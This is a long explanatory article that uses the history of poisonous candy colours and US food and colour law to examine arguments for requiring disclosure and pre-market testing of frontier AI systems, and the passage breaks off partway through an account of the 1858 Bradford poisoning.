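# Poisonous Candy Colours, the 1906 Pure Food and Drug Act and the Case for Disclosure and Pre-Market Testing of AI Systems

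## What is the comparison between poisonous candy and AI systems?

Nineteenth-century confectioners often coloured candy with compounds of lead, arsenic, mercury and copper, which buyers had no way of detecting. The U.S. *Pure food act* (1906), now usually called the Pure Food and Drug Act, banned chrome yellow (lead chromate) and every other "poisonous color" from confectionery, but it set no numerical limits and required no testing before sale. Laws passed in 1938 and 1960 introduced compulsory testing of colours in stages. Some writers on artificial intelligence now cite this history, or related history, to argue that AI companies should have to disclose what they know about their systems and test them before release.

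The AI systems in this comparison are frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. People use the same model for programming, legal questions and companionship. An evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do or how it behaves. One kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that produces a score. Another is red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Neither is much like a chemist's assay for lead. In *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out that the same input can produce different outputs, and that developers deliberately leave the range of uses open, which makes it hard to decide what to measure.

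### The ladder of legal tools

"Disclosure" and "testing" can each mean several different legal rules, and people arguing about AI often switch from one meaning to another. US colour law contains an example of every rule relevant here. Most of the examples below come from *Color Additives History* (2003), a short account by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates food colours. They run roughly from rules that require little before a sale to rules that require a great deal.

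| Tool | What the law does | Example from candy and its colours |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Forbids a substance in a product | Congress banned chrome yellow from confectionery in 1906 |
| Legal limit | Sets a numerical maximum | Titanium dioxide, a white pigment, could make up at most 1% of a food's weight under the rules of 2003 |
| Disclosure | Makes the company state contents, test results or harms | A candy maker who uses the dye FD&C Yellow No. 5 must declare it on the label |
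| Positive list | Permits only named substances | Ponceau 4R, a red dye missing from the US list, led to a recall of strawberry filling |
| Batch certification | Has the government analyse a sample of each batch | A batch of tartrazine becomes "FD&C Yellow No. 5" only after FDA chemists pass it |
| Pre-market testing | Requires safety tests before sale | The sponsor of a new candy dye must supply safety studies |
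| Pre-market approval | Keeps a product off the market until a regulator agrees | No confectioner may use the new dye until the FDA lists it |

Batch certification is narrower than a safety test. It establishes that a batch is clean and is the dye it is supposed to be, but not that the dye is safe to eat in quantity. FDA chemists run at least ten analyses on a sample, including checks for lead, arsenic and mercury, and compare the results with the dye's specification, which includes legal limits. According to the FDA's *Improvements to Color Additive Certificates of Analysis*, certificates for some colours now give measured values down to 2 parts per million for lead and 1 for arsenic. In the autumn of 1950, when the law already required certification of listed colours, many children fell ill after eating an orange Halloween candy that contained 1–2% FD&C Orange No. 1, a colour on the approved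 list. The nearest AI equivalent of batch certification would be a check that the model a company releases is the same one its testers examined.

Requiring testing is also different from requiring approval. A company required only to test a product could dislike the results and release it anyway, but an approval requirement lets somebody else block the release. For colours, approval also includes most of the other tools because, as the FDA's *Color Additives in Foods* explains, it specifies the permitted foods, any maximum amount and the wording of the label declaration.

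### Burden of proof

The burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence, and it matters most when little evidence exists. A product that nobody has studied stays on sale if the government must show harm, but stays off the market if the maker must show safety.

Under the 1906 Act, the burden of proof lay mainly with the government. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026), a student note in the Washington University Law Review, cites the Supreme Court's 1914 ruling in *United States v. Lexington Mill & Elevator Co.* that the government had to establish that an added substance "may render" a food injurious to health. Lindsey thinks the Court took this phrase to require actual rather than probable harm. That reading is doubtful, since "may" ordinarily covers possible injury, but under either reading the government had to provide the evidence. Candy was a partial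 exception because Congress had named chrome yellow in the Act, so a prosecutor who found it in a sweet did not have to prove that the sweet would hurt anyone. For a dye that the Act did not name, the government still had to show that it was poisonous or otherwise harmful.

Modern colour law reverses this by requiring a company that wants to market a new colour to petition the FDA with evidence that it is safe for its intended use. Congress extended a similar requirement to existing colours in 1960, when about 200 were in commercial use. By 2003, only about half of them remained listed. Some of the rest dropped out because no company had enough commercial interest in keeping them, not because they were dangerous.

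### The argument from precedent

Set out in full, the case for learning from candy has six premises:

1. Buyers cannot see the hazard in the product.
2. The market does not remove the hazard.
3. Exposés make it public.
4. A statute follows.
5. The statute works by disclosure and testing.
6. Frontier AI is like the older product in the relevant respects.

The conclusion is that legislators should require disclosure and pre-market testing for frontier AI models.

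Premises 1 to 5 are historical and can be checked against documents. Premise 6 is about AI and combines three claims: users cannot see the hazards, competition does not remove them, and tests exist that would find them. AI testers are less able to find hazards than chemists, who could already detect lead in a sweet. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of an international scientific review, reports that evaluations before deployment do not always predict how a system behaves in the real world.

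Premise 5 is mostly false of the 1906 Act alone. Congress had government chemists examine specimens of goods already manufactured or on sale, and it expressly excused makers of wholesome proprietary foods from having to "disclose their trade formulas". The premise fits colours much better if the laws of 1938 and 1960 are included. The word "works" is also ambiguous, because a statute can operate by disclosure and testing without making anyone safer, and the argument needs it to do both.

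The premises about exposés and statutes, unlike the rest, describe how protection came about. That history may help to predict what legislatures will do, but a hidden hazard is a reason for testing even if no journalist has written about it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, observes that many industries accepted rigorous oversight only after serious incidents. It treats this as a pattern to break, in the hope that AI safety can improve without a catastrophe first.

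### Who has drawn the comparison

Forum AI's *AI Companies Can't Grade Their Own Homework* follows nearly the same sequence, with meat instead of candy. Shoppers in the 1890s could not tell good canned beef from bad by looking at the can, and when they fell ill they could not trace the illness to a product, so they could not punish the seller. In 1906 Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* exposed the packinghouses, and Congress acted the same year. Forum AI compares judging an AI model to judging meat through a sealed can, because a flaw such as political bias might surface only after dozens of exchanges. It uses this history to argue that AI needs independent certifiers, preferably private ones. Forum AI works in AI evaluation, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The events of 1906 also offer little support for private certifiers, since the meat inspectors and food chemists under the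 new laws all worked for the government.

Lindsey's note, published in July 2026, examines how early statutes fail. It compares the Pure Food and Drug Act and the Meat Inspection Act, both passed in 1906, with S.B. 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Their developers would have had to assess the risks and be able to shut a model down completely. Lindsey finds that the food laws and the bill share three faults: a narrow focus, a misplaced burden of proof and industry influence.

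Lindsey argues that the 1906 Act policed the accuracy of ingredient labels but ignored cosmetics and medical devices, and that S.B. 1047 similarly sorted models by cost and computing power instead of by what they could do. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, needed about 3% of the bill's computing threshold, yet on one benchmark it beat frontier models only a few months older. The comparison with cosmetics works because in both cases a dangerous product could fall outside the law. The comparison with labels is weaker because Lindsey writes that manufacturers had to list their ingredients truthfully, but the Act contains no general duty to list them. It required labels to state the quantity of certain drugs, such as morphine and cocaine, and forbade false statements about everything else.

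The parallel on burden of proof is stronger. S.B. 1047 required a risk assessment before release but no government finding that the model was safe, so an unconvincing assessment would not by itself have kept a model off the market. Lindsey's evidence of industry influence comes entirely from the meat law, not from the regulation of candy or colours. The big meatpackers came to support federal inspection on condition that taxpayers paid for it, and Lindsey fears that AI companies would have gained similar influence over the board that S.B. 1047 proposed.

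Lindsey uses the history to argue that regulation succeeds only with technical expertise, central oversight and room to adapt. The note also cites a case of overly strict regulation as a warning. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour and required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of them. Critics have long blamed it for the loss of British carmakers' early lead.

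In *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, Javorsky wants something stronger than the 1906 Act and so bases the case on a later event. The essay opens with Clark Stanley, who sold "snake oil" liniment at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. Federal chemists tested the liniment in 1916 and found mostly mineral oil, and Stanley paid a $20 fine, which is roughly what policing after sale could achieve. Javorsky's turning point is 1937, when a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. A year later, Congress gave the FDA power to review drugs before companies could market them. Javorsky, a physician-scientist at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in frontier AI development, uses this history to argue that AI developers should have to show an agency with the power to audit that their systems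 are safe before releasing them.

The essay argues that drug approval prevents disasters and helps the industry it governs. Thalidomide supports the first claim well. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve the drug for lack of evidence, while abroad it left an estimated 10,000 or more children with severe physical defects. For the second claim, Javorsky credits the FDA with the dominance of American biotechnology, which made up nearly 59% of the sector's global value in 2021. But the essay also notes that almost every country has some version of the FDA, so having such an agency cannot by itself explain the American lead. Javorsky openly acknowledges the model's drawbacks. The number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research fell roughly eightyfold between 1950 and 2010, and in 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm although none of its 11 voting advisers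 had found that the key study supported it.

By the spring of 2026 the drug comparison had reached the White House. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said in May that new models should be released only once proven safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The law and policy forum Just Security judged that the executive order that followed in June rejected the idea. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, thought the order might have created an "FDA for AI" in practice, because companies had held back models under standards that nobody outside could discern.

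Other writers draw on the institutions in the food story rather than the statute. Weidinger and colleagues cite the "Poison Squad", the volunteers on whom the government chemist Harvey Wiley tested food preservatives from 1902, to argue that only a central, well-funded body can run long, large experiments. They mistakenly connect Wiley's campaign with the 1938 law and place the experiments at the FDA. The campaign led to the 1906 Act, and the FDA dates from 1927. These errors do not affect their argument about funding and coordination. In *AI has no future without credible regulation*, Mukunda (2026) treats food safety as one of the causes that built the modern regulatory state and calls for an expert AI agency insulated from politics. Mukunda doubts that the United States can still create one, since the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that a president may dismiss the heads of independent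 agencies at will.

Aviation is another precedent for regulating AI. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic, which develops frontier models, has proposed a regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse a release that fails its tests. Aviation law began differently from food law. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, industry leaders championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed aeroplanes would never reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards.

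## What was in nineteenth-century candy, and who found out?

Much of the bright colour in nineteenth-century candy came from the same powders that artists and house-painters used, which confectioners could buy from apothecaries, pigment shops and wholesalers. The most dangerous were mineral colours, which are made from metal compounds. The table lists the main ones. The details of their chemistry come from McKone (1999), *The Unadulterated History of Food Dyes*, and from *Our Mutual Friend* (2017), an article in the history-of-science magazine Distillations.

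| Pigment | Colour | Compound | Poisonous element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome yellow | Yellow to orange | Lead chromate | Lead |
| Red lead | Orange-red | Lead oxide | Lead |
| White lead | White | Lead carbonate | Lead |
| Vermilion | Red | Mercury sulphide | Mercury |
| Verdigris | Blue-green | Copper acetate | Copper |
| Scheele's green | Green | Copper arsenite | Copper and arsenic |
| White arsenic | White | Arsenic trioxide | Arsenic |

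Some of these substances were more dangerous than others. One small sweet could hold a fatal dose of an arsenic pigment, whereas lead usually did harm through small doses over months. Vermilion barely dissolves, and some people at the time thought it harmless when pure, but dealers often diluted it with red lead. Chemists were still arguing in the 1880s about how dangerous copper was.

### Why makers used them and buyers could not tell

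Most food and clothing was drab until well into the century, as Distillations points out, so a brightly coloured sweet stood out in a shop window. The metal compounds were cheap to use because a tiny amount gave a strong colour. Safe alternatives existed. Scientific American's *Candy and Poison* (1858), a digest of a paper read to the British Association, recommends saffron or turmeric for yellow, cochineal for red, and indigo mixed with a vegetable yellow for green. It says that sweets coloured this way would look just as attractive, and that confectioners chose the poisons to save money.

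Some makers may not have known what they were using. In *Dangers in Food and Drink* (1885), the chemist Elwyn Waller described how New York manufacturers of yellow egg noodles left out the expensive egg and added a yellow colourant, in some cases chrome yellow. Waller thought some of them probably did not know its properties. They used it because their competitors did and because the noodles sold.

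Customers had only the colour to judge by, and a lead yellow can look like a saffron yellow. Familiarity could even lead people to trust the adulterated product. McKone writes that milk tinted with lead chromate was once so common in the United States that people refused white milk, thinking somebody had doctored it.

Sellers could be just as unaware of what was in their goods. The London chemist Friedrich Accum, in *A Treatise on Adulterations of Food* (1820), reprinted an account of a traveller who fell ill three times after eating toasted Gloucester cheese at an inn. A servant then mentioned that a kitten had been sick after eating the rind. The landlady sent the cheese to a local chemist, who found lead in it. The London dealer who had sold the cheese went back to the farmer, who had coloured it with annatto, a plant dye, bought from a travelling merchant. Somebody earlier in the supply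 chain had brightened a poor batch of annatto with vermilion, believing it harmless. The druggist who supplied the vermilion had mixed in red lead to increase his profit, thinking the buyer wanted it for house paint.

### The chemists who found them

Accum's chapter on "poisonous confectionery" is mainly about the cheap sweets that street sellers offered to children. He found that the white comfits consisted chiefly of sugar, starch and Cornish clay. Makers usually coloured the red drops with an inferior vermilion, which generally contained red lead. Some other sweets contained copper.

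Accum also quoted a Mr Miles, who had lodged with a confectioner and watched him colour green sweets with sap green, a dye made from buckthorn berries. Sap green is harmless, but Miles was sure that its manufacturers had been adding copper to brighten it. His samples contained traces of copper, and he believed that the confectioners knew nothing about it. *Candy and Poison* lists sap green among the safe colours, but a confectioner could follow that advice and still sell sweets containing copper.

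McKone, citing the 1822 edition of Accum's treatise, writes that candy was "almost always" contaminated with one or more of six metal compounds. In the 1820 edition, Accum wrote that the red drops were "usually" contaminated and that sweets only "sometimes" contained copper, and he gave no count of samples for either. His book shows that the practice existed and that chemists knew about it, but not how common it was.

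Thirty years later the physician Arthur Hill Hassall took up the subject in London. McKone quotes his analysis of a sugar pigeon made to decorate a cake. Its beak was coloured with pale chrome yellow, its eyes with vermilion and its stand with orange chrome, so a child who ate the whole ornament would have swallowed both lead and mercury. Hassall was especially worried because most of the people eating poisonous candy were children. The problem had not gone away by 1876, when Hassall's *Food*, a manual on detecting adulteration, included a chapter on coloured sugar confectionery.

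The British Association paper reported that confectioners coloured sweets green with copper carbonate, copper arsenite or a paint called Brunswick green; yellow with lead chromate or the plant resin gamboge; red with red lead or vermilion; and white with white lead. Some spread the pigment very thinly over a large surface, but others laid it on thickly. The analyst recovered enough copper arsenite from one table ornament, smaller than a sugar almond, to kill a healthy adult. The digest advised readers to avoid blue and green sweets altogether.

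American evidence reached Congress in 1881, when the House Committee on Epidemic Diseases published a paper by the Boston campaigner George T. Angell in *Adulteration of Food*. Angell cited, among others, S. W. Johnson, a Yale chemistry professor, who listed lead chromate, red lead, vermilion, Prussian blue, copper and arsenic as liable to be found in confectionery but gave no figures.

In an 1887 book, Jesse Park Battershall, a supervisor at the U.S. Customs Service laboratory in New York, reported that 115 of 198 samples of cheap confectionery were adulterated and that 41 of 48 yellow and orange samples (about 85%) contained lead chromate. Health officials had examined the samples, and "adulterated" could also mean that a maker had bulked out the sugar with starch or gypsum. Literary Hub's *When the Food We Ate Was Literally Poison*, an extract from a 2018 book by Deborah Blum, states that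 Battershall tested the samples himself and found dangerous dyes in all 115, but he claimed neither. The lead chromate figure is more useful because it concerns a single pigment that nobody disputed was poisonous.

Neither figure represents all American candy, because the 198 samples came from the cheaper end of the trade. Waller also cautioned that chemists seldom examined a food unless they already suspected it, so their results made the food supply look worse than it was. The Paris municipal laboratory had found more than half of some 6,000 samples bad in one year, but Waller thought adulterated goods made up a small share of everything sold, and dangerous ones an even smaller share.

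Results also varied by place. A Chicago chemist quoted in Angell's paper found tin chloride in 12 of 14 brands of sugar, while Ellen Richards of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found no tin in 60 white sugars bought in Massachusetts. Angell wondered whether two years of public agitation in New England had temporarily cleaned up the market there, as milk scandals often did.

### Testing a sweet for metal

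Nineteenth-century chemists tested for metals mainly by looking for colour changes. To test a sweet for copper, Accum poured ammonia over it and watched for the liquid to turn blue. For lead, he used water containing hydrogen sulphide and a little hydrochloric acid. Any lead formed lead sulphide, which turned the liquid dark brown or black.

By the 1880s chemists had a fuller procedure. They burned the sweet to ash, which removed the sugar and left the minerals. They dissolved the ash in hydrochloric acid and added hydrogen sulphide, which made any copper or lead separate out as a black solid. They filtered this off, then added ammonia and ammonium sulphide to separate out any zinc or chromium. A yellow sweet that yielded both lead and chromium had almost certainly been coloured with chrome yellow.

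Arsenic needed a separate test. The chemist could heat some of the colouring matter in a glass tube, where the arsenic vaporised and settled higher up as tiny white crystals, or boil it in acid with a strip of polished copper, on which arsenic left a grey film. Copper in the colouring was the easiest to measure exactly, because an electric current would deposit it on a platinum dish that the chemist had already weighed.

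An article in *The Medical News, Vol. 50* (1887), a Philadelphia journal, describes a sulphide test that could detect as little as one part of lead chromate in 10,000 parts of dried, powdered cake. The investigators bought cakes from 26 shops and found lead in those from four. In all four shops, the tea buns contained it. Ways to detect the poison had existed at least since Accum's time, but a customer at the counter had neither the reagents nor any reason to suspect a particular sweet.

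### Fast and slow poisoning

People noticed poisoned sweets when the poison acted quickly. In Bradford in 1858, arsenic in peppermint lozenges killed people so suddenly that suspicion fell on the sweets within a day or so. According to a letter reprinted in Jack the Ripper Tour's *The Poisoned Bath Buns Case*, a confectioner admitted mixing about six grains of what he thought was chrome yellow into each bun, and his customers were in agony within hours. The chemist who analysed a bun found orpiment, a yellow arsenic sulphide that the druggist had sold under the wrong name, and said that lead chromate could not have acted so fast or so violently. If the druggist had supplied the chrome yellow the confectioner asked for, the buns might have stayed on sale.

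In 1887 the physician David Denison Stewart reported 64 cases in Philadelphia of poisoning by chrome yellow, which bakers had used to colour buns and cakes. Eight of the patients died in convulsions. Stewart's *Poisoning by Chrome Yellow Used as a Cake Dye* (1889) follows up the survivors and adds 15 more cases, three of them fatal, for a total of 79 cases and 11 deaths. Stewart traced all the cases to two bakers. One of them, Palmer, had earlier used the dye freely for years in another part of the city, and Stewart regretted that he could learn the histories of very few of the customers from that time.

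The case histories show how slowly the poisoning developed. A 47-year-old woman had eaten Palmer's cakes almost daily for fifteen months when Stewart first saw her in June 1887, and had suffered from colic, headaches and exhaustion for about a year. A 61-year-old woman ate the buns for nearly a year before she began to have attacks of severe colic, and all seven members of her family were badly poisoned. In another household, the mother and five of her children had convulsions at about the same time, and four of the children died.

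Stewart re-examined 44 of the survivors about fifteen months after his first report, and the health of 31 was still clearly impaired. Some still had colic or pain around the joints, and three could no longer raise their hands at the wrist.

The diagnosis was sound, since all but one of the 44 had shown a blue line along the gums, a recognised sign of lead poisoning. The line consists of lead sulphide, the same black compound that forms in the chemist's test. A colleague also found lead in the urine of several patients. Without such signs, the illness was easy to mistake for something else. Stewart wrote that other doctors had overlooked many lead cases because they mistook the joint pains for rheumatism, and that he would have missed some himself before he learned from the outbreak to look for lead.

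Stewart may then have started to blame lead too often. He suspected that it had caused kidney disease, chronic heart-valve disease and at least one long-standing case of delusional mania among his hospital patients. He also presumed that it had caused the 61-year-old woman's shaking palsy (now called Parkinson's disease). Some of these suspicions may have been right, but a doctor looking for lead will also find it in patients who would have fallen ill anyway, and Stewart had no comparison group.

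Stewart did not report that candy had made any of his 79 patients ill. They had regularly eaten buns and cakes coloured with chrome yellow, the same pigment used in candy, for months, and a bun is much bigger than a sweet. A child who bought a few coloured drops from different street sellers would have taken in less lead, and no doctor could have traced it to a particular shop. Stewart's cases are good evidence of what chrome yellow does to people who eat it, but they cannot show how many people candy poisoned.

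### How much lead could a sweet contain?

A rough calculation gives an idea of the amounts. In lead chromate, PbCrO₄, the atomic masses are about 207 for lead, 52 for chromium and 64 for the four oxygen atoms, or 323 in all. Lead therefore makes up 207/323, or 64%, of the pigment. Suppose that a yellow sweet weighs 5 g and that 0.1% of it is chrome yellow:

- pigment: 5 g × 0.001 = 5 mg
- lead: 5 mg × 0.64 = 3.2 mg

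The FDA's *Lead in Candy Likely To Be Consumed Frequently by Small Children* (2006), which is still current, recommends a maximum of 0.1 parts per million of lead, or 0.5 micrograms in a 5 g sweet. The imagined Victorian sweet contains 3,200 micrograms, about 6,400 times as much. The recommended maximum is not a legal limit, but the FDA says it is prepared to act against any candy whose lead content may pose a health risk. The agency withdrew an earlier guideline of 0.5 parts per million when it set this one, because its policy is to reduce exposure as far as practicable.

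The 0.1% is an assumption, because chemists who examined candy usually recorded which poisons they found but seldom how much. The poisoned buns provide a rough check, since six grains is about 390 mg, or 0.4% of a 100 g bun. But the pigment was in dough rather than candy, the bun's weight is a guess, and the six grains was the confectioner's estimate. The conclusion does not depend much on the exact share. With a hundredth as much pigment, the sweet would still contain 64 times the FDA's recommended maximum for lead. These figures are for the lead in the sweet, and a child's body would not have absorbed all of it.

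The cake test of 1887 could detect lead chromate at 0.01%, which corresponds to 64 parts per million of lead. A chemist using it would easily have caught the imagined sweet, but could have missed lead in a sweet that contained several hundred times the FDA's current recommended maximum.

### The evidence on deaths

There is no reliable figure for how many people coloured candy killed. In a prize essay on adulteration that Angell quoted to Congress, O. W. Wight, Milwaukee's commissioner of public health, thought it useless even to try to estimate the deaths and sickness that adulterated food and drink caused. He instead inferred the harm from what chemists knew was in the food and what doctors knew those substances did to the body.

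That inference reasonably supports the claim that coloured candy harmed people and probably killed some, but we cannot use it to estimate how many. The acute cases that reached the newspapers often involved arsenic and sometimes had nothing to do with colour. In Philadelphia, a doctor who traced slow poisoning to its source found 11 deaths among the customers of two bakers. Any national total based on that figure would be a guess, since nobody knows how many bakers used the dye as heavily or how the doses in candy compared. We also cannot assume that there were no unrecorded deaths, because a child who died in convulsions after months of small doses could easily have been recorded as dying of something else.

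### The New York seizure and the *Puck* cover

According to Distillations, New York's health board destroyed over 72,000 pounds (about 33 tonnes) of adulterated candy in 1884. The seizure was unusual, since officials enforcing food laws paid more attention to meat, milk and bread. The figure needs some caution because Distillations cites no record from the period for it. A table of food inspections in The City Record, New York's official journal, for 21 February 1885 lists 3,344 pounds of confectionery "condemned and seized", less than a twentieth as much. The two figures may cover different periods, so the smaller one does not disprove the larger. As in Battershall's figures, "adulterated" does not necessarily mean poisonous here.

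A few weeks before that table appeared, the subject made the cover of *Puck*, a popular satirical magazine. Joseph Keppler's *Our mutual friend* (1885), dated 7 January, shows two dignified men outside a confectioner's shop, each offering an arm to a tall striped stick of candy. The candy brings both men business, since one is a doctor and the other is either an undertaker (according to Distillations) or a sexton, who looks after a church and its graveyard (according to Google Arts & Culture).

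Keppler labelled each stripe with the name of a substance of that colour. From top to bottom, the substances are chrome green, chalk, red lead, arsenic, chrome yellow, vermilion, arsenic again, verdigris and glucose. Chalk and glucose were cheap fillers, and chalk at least was harmless, but most of the others were pigments that chemists had been reporting in sweets for decades. Distillations suggests that publicity about the New York seizure may have prompted the drawing, but the only evidence it offers is that the dates fit.

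## Was poisonous colouring lawful before 1906?

When Keppler drew his candy stick in January 1885, no national law stopped an American confectioner from colouring sweets with chrome yellow. Illinois, however, had made it a crime in 1874 to fraudulently adulterate candy with anything poisonous. The U.S. Department of Agriculture's *Foods and Food Control* (1902) gives the penalty as up to a year in jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. The common claim that nobody regulated toxic candy colours before 1906 is therefore roughly true of federal law but false of many states.

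On 5 May 1898 Congress banned poisonous colours in candy made or sold in the District of Columbia, for which it legislates much as a state legislature does for a state. Ten years earlier it had forbidden anyone in the District to colour any food in a way that made it injurious to health. For the rest of the country, Congress had mostly passed food laws to raise revenue. Its 1896 law on "filled cheese", made with fats foreign to milk, charged each factory $400 a year, fixed the size of the lettering on the packages and let revenue officials test the cheese for harmful ingredients. No federal official had that power over candy on sale in the states.

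### What the state laws banned

The chemist W. D. Bigelow compiled the department's collection of food laws in six parts between 1902 and 1904. The first part covers 13 states and territories, counting the District of Columbia, and nine of them had a separate law on candy:

| Jurisdiction | Date of candy law | Maximum fine | Officer responsible for enforcing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | 1895 | $100 | Dairy commissioner |
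| Alabama | In the code of 1896 | $500 | None |
| Georgia | 1896 | $1,000 | None |
| Florida | 1897 | $100 | None |
| California | In the code of 1897 | Not stated in the section | None |
| District of Columbia | 1898 | $100 | Health officer |
| Idaho | 1899 | $100 | None |
| Delaware | 1899 | $100 | None |
| Arkansas | 1901 | $100 | None |

The second part has candy sections for nine of its ten states, the exception being Kansas. That brings the total so far to 18 of 23 jurisdictions, with the states in the other four parts still to count. This count understates the protection on paper, because Alaska and Hawaii had no candy law but banned harmful additions to food in general.

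The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Prevent the Adulteration of Candy*, approved on 9 March 1899, is typical. It prohibited making for sale, or knowingly selling, candy adulterated with "terra alba, barytes, talc, or any other mineral substance", with poisonous colours or flavours, or with other ingredients harmful to health. Terra alba (powdered gypsum), barytes (barium sulphate) and talc are cheap white powders that could replace some of the sugar. An offender paid between $50 and $100, and the attorney general had the candy destroyed. Florida, Georgia, Idaho and the District of Columbia used almost identical wording, so their legislators probably copied one another or a shared draft. Congress reused most of the formula in the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 and added chrome yellow to the list.

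The formula included the words "any other mineral substance", so a prosecutor did not have to prove that a mineral colour such as chrome yellow, red lead or vermilion was poisonous. A chemist only had to find it in the sweet. Coal-tar colours, the synthetic organic dyes first made from by-products of coal processing, are not minerals, so the prosecutor had to prove that they were poisonous.

California's law banned terra alba and "any other deleterious substance" without naming colours or minerals in general, so a defendant could dispute whether a given pigment was harmful. Frank Green, chemist to the San Francisco board of health, described the same problem with the state's wine law, under which defendants could find experts to defend the usual preservatives. Arkansas legislators garbled the formula in 1901. Read literally, their version banned a poisonous colour only if it was a mineral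 or was mixed with one.

None of the nine laws set a numerical limit for a colour, although legislators were used to setting them for other foods. The District of Columbia's general food law of February 1898 required at least 3.5% fat in milk and 4% acetic acid in vinegar, and allowed no more than 12% water in butter. Connecticut had a numerical threshold for alcohol in candy. Sweets containing syrup that was 1% or more alcohol came under the liquor laws.

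A complete ban needs no stated limit, since any amount breaks it, but in practice the limit was the smallest amount a chemist's test could detect. The laws also contained no guidance on traces that a confectioner had not knowingly added, such as the copper that Accum's informant found in sap green.

### Why the laws did little

In seven of the nine jurisdictions, no officer had the job of enforcing the candy law. Idaho told its prosecutors to take up complaints, but somebody had to complain first, and a parent whose child had colic had little reason to suspect a yellow sweet.

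The officers these states did appoint oversaw other products. Alabama's commissioner of agriculture investigated oleomargarine, a butter substitute. Georgia's inspectors examined liquor, Delaware's examined flour, and California had a dairy bureau. One reason is that, according to the FDA, states adopted their earliest food standards to protect local farm products, such as Vermont maple syrup, from imitations. Dairy farmers knew they were losing sales to oleomargarine and could press for an inspector.

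Washington had a health officer, a chemist and inspectors. Its rules required most cowsheds to hold at least 600 cubic feet of air per cow, and food inspectors to check the meat, poultry, game and vegetables at the markets every morning. Inspectors could see or smell bad meat, but detecting lead in a sweet took a laboratory test.

Connecticut came closest to a working system. Its agricultural experiment station analysed suspect foods, and the dairy commissioner passed the results to prosecutors. The legislature gave the station an extra $2,500 a year to cover every kind of food. Illinois had a food commissioner by 1902, with a state analyst and up to six inspectors, but one of the commissioner's two assistants had to be a dairy expert.

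Connecticut, Massachusetts and New York passed laws against adulteration in the early 1880s, but Distillations reports that business opposition weakened the laws and hampered enforcement. This helps to explain why New York's candy seizure of 1884 attracted notice. The magazine does not identify the opponents, so we cannot tell how much of the resistance came from confectioners.

State borders made these problems worse. Under the usual statutory wording, a manufacturer broke the law by making the candy, whether or not he knew what was in the colouring, but a shopkeeper broke it only if he sold the candy "knowingly". Suppose a Philadelphia factory sent drops coloured with lead to a shop in Georgia. Georgia could not prosecute the factory for what it did in Pennsylvania, and the shopkeeper had a good defence because he had probably never had the drops analysed. Delaware may have been stricter,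 because its penalty clause left out "knowingly". But a Delaware shopkeeper would still have paid the fine for a pigment the factory chose.

### The confectioners police themselves

In 1884, the year of the New York seizure, representatives of 69 manufacturing firms met in Chicago and founded the National Confectioners Association. According to *Food products*, a trade account written after the First World War, the association's motto was to raise the standard of confectionery and "absolutely to prevent adulteration".

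Honest makers had a commercial reason to want a rule that bound everyone. A confectioner who coloured sweets with saffron paid more than a rival who used chrome yellow, and customers would not pay extra for a safer sweet that looked the same. Waller had seen the same pressure among New York's noodle makers. An enforced ban would have removed the rival's advantage. It would also have protected careful firms from scares, since a newspaper report of a poisoned child could put parents off all candy.

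Others made this argument about food generally. The Wyoming Experiment Station said that requiring sellers to tell customers what they were buying saved makers of pure goods from "compet[ing] blindly" against adulterators. In 1906 the New York Times quoted Representative Mann, defending the House version of the pure food bill, as saying that "everywhere the honest dealer is met with competition by adulterated or short weight goods".

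It is much harder to show that the association's efforts worked. *Food products* credits the leading confectioners with having "doubtless" eliminated harmful ingredients and poisonous colours. But it also mentions the many state and federal laws passed by then, and it offers no way to separate the laws' effect from the firms'.

In 1899, seven years before the federal law, the American Confectioners' Association insisted that poisonous candy had "entirely disappeared from the market" and that makers strictly obeyed the laws against it in almost every state (Schultz, *Unsafe in Candy Land*, 2013). It is hard to see how the association could have known this, since most of the candy laws in the table had no officer to enforce them. Schultz found many articles from the 1890s and early 1900s about children sickened or killed by adulterated candy. Those reports are weak evidence about colours in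 particular. A newspaper could blame candy for a sudden illness without a chemist's analysis, and some of the adulterants that Schultz lists, such as fusel oil, an ingredient of lacquer solvents, were not colourants.

Some improvement is still likely. Mann, who wanted a new law, told the House that adulteration had fallen markedly since the campaign for pure food began. But he was talking about all food, and he credited public agitation. Nobody in the trade supported its claims with chemical tests of candy from before and after 1884. The association also had no authority over firms that never joined.

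### The Bradford poisoning

Britain's best-known case of poisoned candy was an accident with a filler. In October 1858 Joseph Neal, a Bradford confectioner, sent his lodger to a druggist for "daff", the local name for powdered gypsum, which he used to replace some of the sugar. The druggist, Charles Hodgson, was ill in bed. His assistant, William Goddard, who had been in the job only a few weeks, scooped 12 pounds of white powder from the wrong barrel, which contained arsenic trioxide. The sweetmaker who mixed the lozenges began vomiting, and the finished batch was an odd colour, but Neal sold it at a discount to a market trader known as Humbug Billy.

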